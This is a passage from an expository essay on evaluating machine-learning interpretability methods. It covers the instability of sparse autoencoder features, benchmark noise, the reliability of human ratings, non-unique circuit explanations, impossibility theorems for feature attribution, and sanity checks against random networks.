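LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being faulty because, like the faithfulness scores, they measure different quantities. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the network by making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may produce networks that are easier to explain, but it can't show which method was right about a network trained in the ordinary way. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw.

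### Small changes to the input

Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which methods such as LIME and SHAP gave unstable explanations. However, requiring similar inputs always to get similar explanations is too strict, because the correct explanations sometimes differ. Suppose a lender's network scores applicants on their debt if they earn at least £30,000 and on their savings if they earn less. The correct explanations for applicants who earn £29,999 and £30,001 are completely different, so a method that gave both the same explanation would be wrong about at least one.

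When two similar inputs get different explanations, the explanation method is at fault only if the network processes both inputs in the same way. Researchers can check that the outputs are similar, but the network could still have computed them differently.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Inconsistent results from the same method are harder to excuse. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs had the same design, received the same text in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights.

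Each SAE had about 33,000 features in no meaningful order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match features across SAEs. A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights determine what it contributes when the SAE rebuilds the representation. Paulo and Belrose compared these weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible.

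Suppose the first SAE has features A and B, and the second has C and D, with these similarities:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Pairing A with C and B with D gives an average of 0.825, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.55. The algorithm therefore pairs B with D, even though B is slightly more similar to C, because C can have only one partner.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so these results probably don't depend much on the exact cut-off.

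The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased as features were added. An older SAE design was more stable, and earlier studies that used it with fewer features found that more than 90% were shared. The low overlap is therefore a property of particular kinds of SAE, not of SAEs in general.

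A repeat is also informative only if it is independent. Another group matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that built those SAEs that all the SAEs started from the same random seed, and they think the successful matching probably depended on the shared seed.

### Several good explanations or a faulty instrument

The features that appeared in only one SAE were not necessarily mistakes. Paulo and Belrose generated a description of each feature and scored how well it predicted when the feature would be active. Descriptions of shared features scored higher on average, but many descriptions of unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE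 responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Instability may therefore mean that several good explanations exist and each training run finds one of them. For example, one SAE trained on legal texts and recipes in French and English might learn the features "French", "English", "legal text" and "recipe", while another learns "French legal text", "French recipe", "English legal text" and "English recipe". The first describes each text with two active features and the second with one. The two SAEs share no features, yet both describe every text correctly.

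Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up a representation, not as a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses. On this view, SAEs are still useful, but they can't do some of what people hoped. For example, a failed search for a deceit feature becomes even weaker evidence of honesty, because an SAE trained with another seed might have contained one.

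The defence that two different explanations can both be good also needs evidence in each case, because SAE training can settle on many different solutions and some may be worse than others. Each explanation must pass its own test, such as predicting what happens when researchers change the feature.

### Repeating a benchmark

The same defence is not available for scores, since a benchmark that runs twice on one SAE ought to give the same number. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six benchmarks in SAEBench, the standard collection. Researchers use them to choose between SAE designs, often on the basis of small differences. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

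smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores, a measure of their spread. The √2 is there because both SAEs' scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the multiplier for 95% confidence when s comes from only five runs. These are the results for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
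| sae-probes | Whether five features are enough to classify texts, in 113 tasks | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact, such as a city's country, but not others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | Whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR | Whether deleting ten features stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | 0.174 | 0.031 |
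| TPP | Whether deleting ten features harms the recognition of one class but not others | 0.025 | 0.039 |

TPP's smallest reliable difference is larger than its average score, so a single run could not distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero. The sixth benchmark, sparse probing, is an older and somewhat noisier version of sae-probes with only five datasets.

Retraining an SAE also changes its score, so low noise on a single SAE is not enough to compare designs. Chanin trained four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. He then split the variation in each score into differences between versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and changes between training stages. If a score were pure noise, there would be less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of differences between versions accounting for more than 20% of its variation.

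Only seven of 34 scores passed this test. Four were basic measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the representation. The other three were two settings of sae-probes and one RAVEL score.

Sparse probing with one feature gives consistent scores that can still mislead. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE, the score's standard deviation was only 1.2% of its average. Across the 12 trained SAEs, however, the seed accounted for 71% of the variation in scores and the version for 5%, so a researcher who trained one SAE of each version would mostly be comparing seeds.

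Nine of the 34 scores (26%) picked a different best version with each of the three seeds. A score that picked winners at random would do so about 38% of the time, so the result is less bad than it sounds, and Chanin treats the count only as an illustration.

The four basic measures ranked the versions in the same order with every seed, so the versions differed consistently in some respects. Equal quality may therefore not explain why the benchmarks didn't reliably separate them. The benchmarks agreed more on four SAEs that differed more, with an average correlation between their rankings of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar SAEs. They seem able to detect large differences between SAEs, but researchers usually need them to detect small ones.

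### Repeatable scores that miss a fault

Chanin also damaged an SAE on purpose, by shuffling its decoder weights among the features. Each feature was still active on the same texts as before, but now contributed what another feature should have contributed. Three benchmarks could not tell the damaged SAE from the original:

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
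| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The first three benchmarks use only information about when features are active, which depends on the encoder. Chanin rates sae-probes the most reliable of the six benchmarks, yet an SAE with a useless decoder got the same score on it. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by turning features up or down, which uses the decoder, but not to someone who wants features only as detectors.

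Chanin counts TPP among the benchmarks that detected the damage. I find the TPP result less convincing than those for RAVEL and SCR, because TPP's score fell by 0.042, which is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of its scores for the undamaged SAE.

SCR detected the shuffled decoder but gave misleading scores in other tests. Chanin built a perfect SAE for artificial data made from known features, and SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. When SCR deleted 500 features instead of ten, better SAEs tended to score lower. With 500 deletions, SCR and TPP scores also fell as SAEs were trained for longer on a real language model. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics, though he tested them this way on only one language model.

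### People who rate explanations

When people score explanations, the usual check is to have several people rate the same ones. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because people who mostly give 4 out of 5 will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Alpha can be about 0 even when two raters never differ by more than one point. Suppose they rate 100 explanations, and each gives 4 to half of them and 5 to the other half. If they give the same rating to 50 explanations, alpha is about 0, because chance would also produce 50% agreement.

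*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a system that stores statistics about a network's parts in structured records, which a language model uses to answer questions about the network. Nine people rated the system's answers about a network that generates faces, and nine rated its answers about an image classifier. They scored seven qualities, including faithfulness and usefulness, from 1 to 5, and the average was about 4 for both networks.

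The average alpha was 0.021 for the face network and −0.009 for the classifier. Chouman and colleagues cite 0.667 as the level below which conclusions are only tentative. But they also report what they call strong practical agreement, with two raters within one point of each other 78.4% of the time for the face network and 75.9% for the classifier.

Chance could produce agreement like this. Suppose raters ignored the answers and gave a 4 half the time, a 3 a quarter of the time and a 5 the rest of the time. Their average would be 4. Two raters would differ by two points only when one gave a 3 and the other a 5, which would happen 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time. So they would be within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, more often than the real raters were.

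Chouman and colleagues attribute the low alphas to experts being about half a point stricter than beginners. A constant gap like this would lower alpha even if everyone ranked the answers the same way. But they tested only whether raters ranked the seven qualities the same way, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the classifier, so strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Alpha would also be low if all the answers were about equally good, because there would be few differences for raters to agree on. The average of 4 could then be a fair summary, but the ratings still couldn't show which answers were better.

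Averaging over more people helps. Chouman and colleagues also report the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. For the face network it was 0.066 for a single rater and 0.377 for the average of nine, which is still poor by the standard they cite. A common formula gives the reliability of an average over n raters when a single rater's reliability is r:

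reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.066, it would take about 57 raters to reach 0.8.

Language models are cheaper raters than people, but the choice of model affects the result. People rated the faithfulness of the answers about the face network 4.03 on average, GPT-5.1 rated it 3.94, and Claude Opus rated it 4.74. The two models' scores differed by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 between beginners and experts.

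## Objectivity and whether there is one right explanation

If Claude Opus rates an explanation higher than GPT-5.1 does, the rating depends partly on which model gave it. The obvious remedy is to ask for explanations that are objective, but "objective" can mean at least three things:

- **Free of taste:** the explanation does not depend on what looks reasonable to people.
- **Independent of method:** other sound methods would give the same explanation.
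- **Unique:** the evidence from the network rules out every rival explanation.

An explanation can be objective in one of these senses but not the others. For example, a gradient map doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but another method may give a different map for the same prediction. Even if every method gave the same map, a different map might fit the network just as well.

### Scoring objectiveness without an answer key

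In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) complained that some methods aim for plausible attribution maps instead of faithful ones. They proposed four metrics to measure the difference.

The main one compares a map with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when the pixel is revealed, over every order in which the pixels could be revealed. Hidden pixels have the average colour. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the network's output is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the first visible, 0.3 with only the second visible and 0.9 with both visible. The values are

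first pixel: ((0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)) / 2 = 0.5

second pixel: ((0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)) / 2 = 0.3

Real images have far too many combinations to try them all, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the values from random samples. They compared averages over many pixels because averaging partly cancels the errors in single estimates.

| Metric | How it works | Sense of objectivity |
|---|---|---|
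| Pixel bias | Scale the map and the Shapley values to the same overall size, then compare their averages over the map's highest or lowest pixels | Free of taste |
| Unexplained features | Hide the pixels that hold the lowest 5% of the map's total score, and measure how much a late layer's representation changes | Free of taste |
| Non-robustness | Cover half the image, compute the map again, and compare the scores in the other half | None directly, since this measures reliability |
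| Mutual verification | Measure the difference between two methods' maps | Independent of method |

The methods rank differently on different metrics. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, LIME left the fewest features unexplained, with a score of 0.54 compared with 0.99 for DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. But LIME also had the worst non-robustness score, 6.80, while the other methods scored between 0.47 and 1.30.

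The pixel-bias metric treats Shapley values as correct, so it does have a ground truth, despite the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not automatically favour methods based on Shapley values, since a different kind of method had less bias than DeepSHAP. Still, someone had to choose Shapley values as the standard and the average colour as the replacement. None of the four metrics tests whether the network has only one right explanation.

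### Two copies of the same computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how uniqueness can fail in a network with one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X

B = X

output = A or B

If a researcher removes B by fixing it at 0, the output still always equals X. A is therefore a perfect circuit by itself, and so is B. The two circuits are incompatible, because one locates the computation in A and the other in B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since each has one unit. Any other preference that treats the units alike also fails to decide, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

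An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out the alternatives. Here, ordinary inputs don't provide enough evidence to do that. Removing one unit at a time is even more misleading because neither removal changes anything, so a researcher might conclude that neither unit matters.

More informative experiments solve the problem in this network. Suppose a researcher forces one unit to be 1 while the input is 0, and asks what each circuit predicts when every unit outside it is fixed at 0:

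| Experiment | Network's output | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts all four outputs. Establishing this was easy because the researcher knew which units to force. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would reveal it.

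### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched for explanations of networks small enough to make this possible. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is whether two binary inputs differ.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that did the task perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". Often several interpretations fit. Suppose a unit's value is 0 when both switches are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The unit computes "or" if values above 0.5 count as "true", but "and" if only values above 1.5 do. In total, the circuits had 45,543 interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer, an average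 of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one switch is on, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first or only the second is on. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's units, including some for each algorithm.

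When the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Some of this ambiguity arises because the test required a circuit only to be sufficient, so a circuit with a useless extra unit could count as a separate one. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal reason for leaving out each part. XOR is also an unusually easy task, with only four input combinations to constrain the interpretation. Training one network to compute several logical operations reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four operations.

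A larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s had the same problem. The search found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This doesn't prove that language models are equally ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The search that started with algorithms relied on causal abstraction, which matches an algorithm's variables to a network's internal states and then tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state. For example, the sentence "Ann and Ben found a map, and Ben gave it to" should end with "Ann". A simple algorithm can complete it with one variable, which records whether the giver was named first. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first.

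Researchers test the match with an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on another sentence, in which the person named first is the giver.
2. They copy the part of the representation that supposedly holds the variable into the run on the sentence about Ann and Ben.
3. They check whether the answer changes to "Ben", as it would in the algorithm.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result. This is a demanding test, but its meaning depends on how researchers are allowed to look for the variable. They can look in single units, in directions across many units found by rotating the representation, or in the output of a second network that transforms the representation non-linearly.

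Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation may be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different representations.
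- In every layer, some representation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, a complicated enough transformation can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own representation, so the table can list the value the algorithm's variable should have for each one. The table can also map each swapped representation to one that produces the output the algorithm predicts, because every output is reachable. The match then comes from the table's contents rather than from how the network does the task.

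Experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for sentences like the one about Ann and Ben on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear transformation, they reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But another algorithm, for a number-comparison task, stayed near 50% with every kind of transformation they tried. They suspect their transformations were not powerful enough.

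Allowing only rotations makes the test more informative. For the largest language model, accuracy with rotations rose during training along with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence that the model stores the information in directions, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even rotations may add something the model lacks. If the model stores some information non-linearly, a search limited to rotations could miss it.

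Testing a match on new kinds of input may be a better safeguard. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in the sentences used to find the match. But when the names were familiar, the matches worked on new sentences even in random models, so researchers have to decide how different the test inputs should be.

### When a unique score answers the wrong question

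Shapley values avoid this ambiguity, because no other set of scores satisfies a certain list of mathematical requirements. Two of these requirements are at the centre of a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a comparison group.
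- **Linear:** if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose three models decide on loans from income alone. They score an applicant who earns £30,000, and the comparison group is one person who earns £50,000.

| Model | Chance of approval at £30,000 | At £35,000 | At £50,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
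| Rising | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With only one input, completeness determines the score. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for all three models, even though earning £5,000 more would help the applicant under one model, hurt them under another and make no difference under the third.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously within a range around its current value, and some of the comparison group must lie outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

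Now suppose someone uses the score to guess whether a small rise in income would help. Let p be the lowest chance of guessing correctly for any model in which it helps, and q the lowest chance for any model in which it hurts. Then, however the person uses the score,

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, so the score offers no guaranteed improvement on guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the effect could be predicted from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

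Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials that used the scores in this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules about who could join a trial had no effect on survival results. They recommend running the model many times with different values of the input and observing the results. The theorem does not rule out every attribution method. The plain gradient, for example, reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change matters.

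The theorem assumes flexible models, but attribution can also fail for very simple ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs instead of individual inputs can avoid the problem.

Once someone has chosen the comparison group, the network completely determines an exact SHAP score. The score can still be useless for deciding whether an applicant should try to earn more. So besides being unique, an explanation has to answer the question people are asking.

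### Choosing the question before the answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state the question first. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) Researchers would make three choices before looking for an explanation:

- **The questions:** which questions about the network the explanation should answer, and how much weight each has.
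- **The admissible explanations:** for example, all circuits, or all lists of up to ten rules.
- **The measure of error:** how to compare the explanation's answers with what the network does.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D is the chosen measure of error. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest L. Finding it is what the paper calls an "objective inference problem", because the result depends on the network and the three choices, not on which explanation looks best to the researcher.

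Suppose the four experiments in the table for the network with two copies are equally important questions, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The circuit with only A has an error of 25%, as does the circuit with only B. An empty circuit, which always predicts 0, has an error of 75%, and the circuit with both units has an error of 0%. The circuit with both units is therefore the single best explanation.

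*Statistics and explainability* (2024) similarly argues that an explanation is wrong only if it is too far from the true value of a well-defined quantity, and that human studies are therefore unnecessary. That goes too far. A SHAP score can exactly match the quantity it is meant to estimate and still mislead a loan applicant, so someone has to check that the quantity is the one people need.

The Dead Salmons paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and they need different remedies.

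Estimation error occurs when the result depends on the researcher's particular data, settings or random seed, as when sparse autoencoders learn different features from different seeds. In the toy network, a researcher who by chance never forced B would see no difference between A alone and the full circuit. More data can help, and researchers should report how uncertain the result is.

Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. For example, if only circuits with one unit were allowed, the best one would get a quarter of the answers wrong. The paper recommends that researchers report the lowest error because it reveals this problem.

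Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Repeating the experiments with ordinary inputs would never separate A from B. If redundant pathways are the cause, researchers can run more informative experiments, such as forcing A to 1 and observing what happens. They can restrict the admissible explanations when these are too flexible, as with Sutter and colleagues' non-linear transformations. If a tie remains, they should report all the tied explanations instead of picking one.

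The last failure is drawing a conclusion that the measurement doesn't support. For example, a researcher might treat a successful probe as proof that the network uses a concept, or a SHAP score of zero as proof that income has no effect. More data, a better fit or a unique answer would not fix this mistake.

The framework lets people choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, as long as they disclose the choice. A lender, for example, could disclose which comparison group it used. The result is objective relative to those choices, and other people can then dispute them.

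### One true algorithm or many useful models

Realists think that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. Pragmatists think that an explanation is a model built for a purpose, so different purposes can call for different explanations. The Dead Salmons paper takes the pragmatist view, but its argument does not require realists to give up theirs. A realist who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the other candidates, so identifiability matters to both sides.

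Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations of a network agreed about every possible experiment, it would be hard to say what made one true and the other false. But many of the competing explanations that researchers find disagree about some experiments. Circuits A and B, for example, agree about ordinary inputs but disagree about what happens when someone fixes the value of one unit, so an experiment can show that both are incomplete.

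Realists can also point out, correctly, that researchers know every weight in a network, so there is a fact about how its parts affect each other. That fact still allows more than one explanation, because any explanation has to leave things out. For example, someone who wants to predict ordinary outputs can leave out the second copy, which someone repairing the network would need to include.

A dispute over interchange interventions shows that whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose. Critics argued that swapping in internal values from another input can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the explanation still lets people predict and control what the network does. That reply works for someone who wants to control a model through such swaps, but not for someone who wants to know how it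 works when nobody intervenes.

*Position* (2026) takes the pragmatist view further. It criticises scores that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless", and argues that researchers should check that each automatic score predicts how well people do on a specific task. It concedes that this does not fully connect explanations to a model's internals. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would do well on such a test because the highlights help people make decisions, even though they are not faithful.

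Pragmatists are right that no single simplification suits every purpose, but an explanation's success at one purpose is weak evidence that it will serve another. For example, an engineer could use A alone to predict the toy network's output for every ordinary input. But if she then removed A to switch the behaviour off, the output would stay the same.

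## Validity of the scores given to explanations

Circuit A reproduces every ordinary output of the toy network, so a test with ordinary inputs would give it a perfect score for faithfulness. Whether that score measures faithfulness is a question of construct validity. Psychologists have worried about such questions for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or reasoning directly.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a property gets its meaning from its relations to other properties, so a valid reasoning test should correlate with tests of working memory and whatever else the theory links to reasoning. Messick, and later Kane, asked whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Borsboom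 holds that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores.

Freiesleben prefers the first account for tests of language models, because it is hard to show that a model has "reasoning" as an internal attribute. Explanations are an easier case for Borsboom. A psychologist can't halve someone's reasoning ability to see whether the test score falls, but a researcher can spoil an explanation on purpose. Between them, the accounts suggest four checks on a score for explanations:

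- It falls when someone makes the explanation worse.
- It is higher for a trained network than for one with random weights, if it is supposed to show what the network has learned.
- It is highest for the correct explanation when people know which one that is.
- It agrees with other measures of the same property.

The last check is the weakest, since two scores can agree because they share a flaw. It also applies only to scores that measure the same property. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for example, measure different properties.

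### Attribution maps of scrambled networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues computed attribution maps for image networks, replaced the networks' weights with random ones, and computed the maps again. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recounts that many methods produced nearly the same map both times. Many maps also changed little when the network was trained on shuffled labels, and many looked like the output of a simple edge detector. Guided Backprop was among the methods that failed, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed.

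Leavitt and Morcos think the failures went unnoticed because edges stand out to people too. A map that traces the outline of a cat looks like a sensible explanation of how a network recognises cats, regardless of how the network actually recognises them.

Yona and Greenfeld criticized the test itself in 2021, arguing that some of the similarity came from the images and tasks, not from the attribution methods. For example, some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which is zero for black pixels. Their maps of a handwritten digit on a black background are therefore blank everywhere except on the strokes, whatever the network's weights, so the maps of a trained and a random network agree over most of the picture.

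Binder and colleagues raised two more objections in 2023. First, Adebayo and colleagues often scrambled a network one layer at a time, starting from the output. The lower layers then still work, and strong signals from them tend to stay strong, so even a good map should change only partly. Second, uninformative maps can do very well on the test. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would pass because its maps would always change. The test can expose a map that ignores the network, but passing it is little evidence that a map is faithful.

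### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

- one with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones
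- one like this that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input
- the original model before its first step of training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding every time a word appeared

For each SAE, a language model described the texts that activated each of 100 randomly chosen features. The model was then given texts with certain words marked, and used the descriptions to judge which marks were in the right places. The score was the AUC of these judgements, where guessing gives 0.5.

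The control scored close to 0.5, but the random models scored much closer to the trained ones. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the Pythia models grew. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the representation showed a similar pattern. Earlier work found that the marking test's scores correlate with those of an older and more expensive method, so the test did well on the fourth check, but it still gave random and trained models similar scores.

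It isn't mysterious that random networks contain features people can describe. Suppose a representation is the sum of two active features with directions d₁ and d₂ and strengths z₁ and z₂. If a layer multiplies the representation by a matrix of random weights W, the result is

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The same two features remain at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. This formula leaves out some of what a real layer does, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks preserve such structure and may even strengthen it. They leave open whether preservation or strengthening explains the results for language models. In the control, a word has no consistent direction to begin with, so the network has no such structure to preserve.

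Most features of the random models were correspondingly simple. One was active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by entropy, which is low when a feature's activity is concentrated on a few words:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the i-th word. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random models it stayed low. Entropy alone would be a poor score, because the control had high entropy throughout. The trained models differed in that some of their features were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

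Heap and colleagues accept that a random network may compute something, if only by passing words along, and that the SAEs may have described it correctly. If so, the marking test is a valid measure of whether a description fits a feature, but a high score is not evidence that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues do not deny that SAEs may find more in trained models. In earlier work, scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones.

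### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE rather than the language model. They trained three restricted versions. The first had a decoder with fixed, random feature directions, and the second had a random encoder in which only the activation thresholds could change. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

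These are the averages over three seeds for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model:

| Version | Share of variation rebuilt | Classifying texts with one feature | Editing one fact but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

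In a test of whether descriptions predict a feature's activity, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the handicapped versions match fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever handicapped version did best on each test, and no single version matched it on all of them. Across their designs, layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of 60 comparisons on the other two tests in the table. With only three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

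The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature learned by the SAE. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with a learned feature to about 0.31. Scores then fell to 0.637 for classifying and 0.681 for editing, still a surprisingly small loss.

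The good classification score of the version with a random decoder is easier to explain, because the test uses only the encoder, which was trained normally in that version. The random encoder's score of 0.638 is more worrying. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random encoder achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Among more than 73,000 features, some will match almost any topic by luck. An SAE's score on this test therefore means little until someone subtracts a random encoder's score.

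### Significance against random networks

A comparison with one random network leaves open how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test:

1. Apply an interpretability method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Make B random versions of the network and apply the same method to each.
3. Count the random versions that score at least as high as the trained network, and call this number k.

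The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

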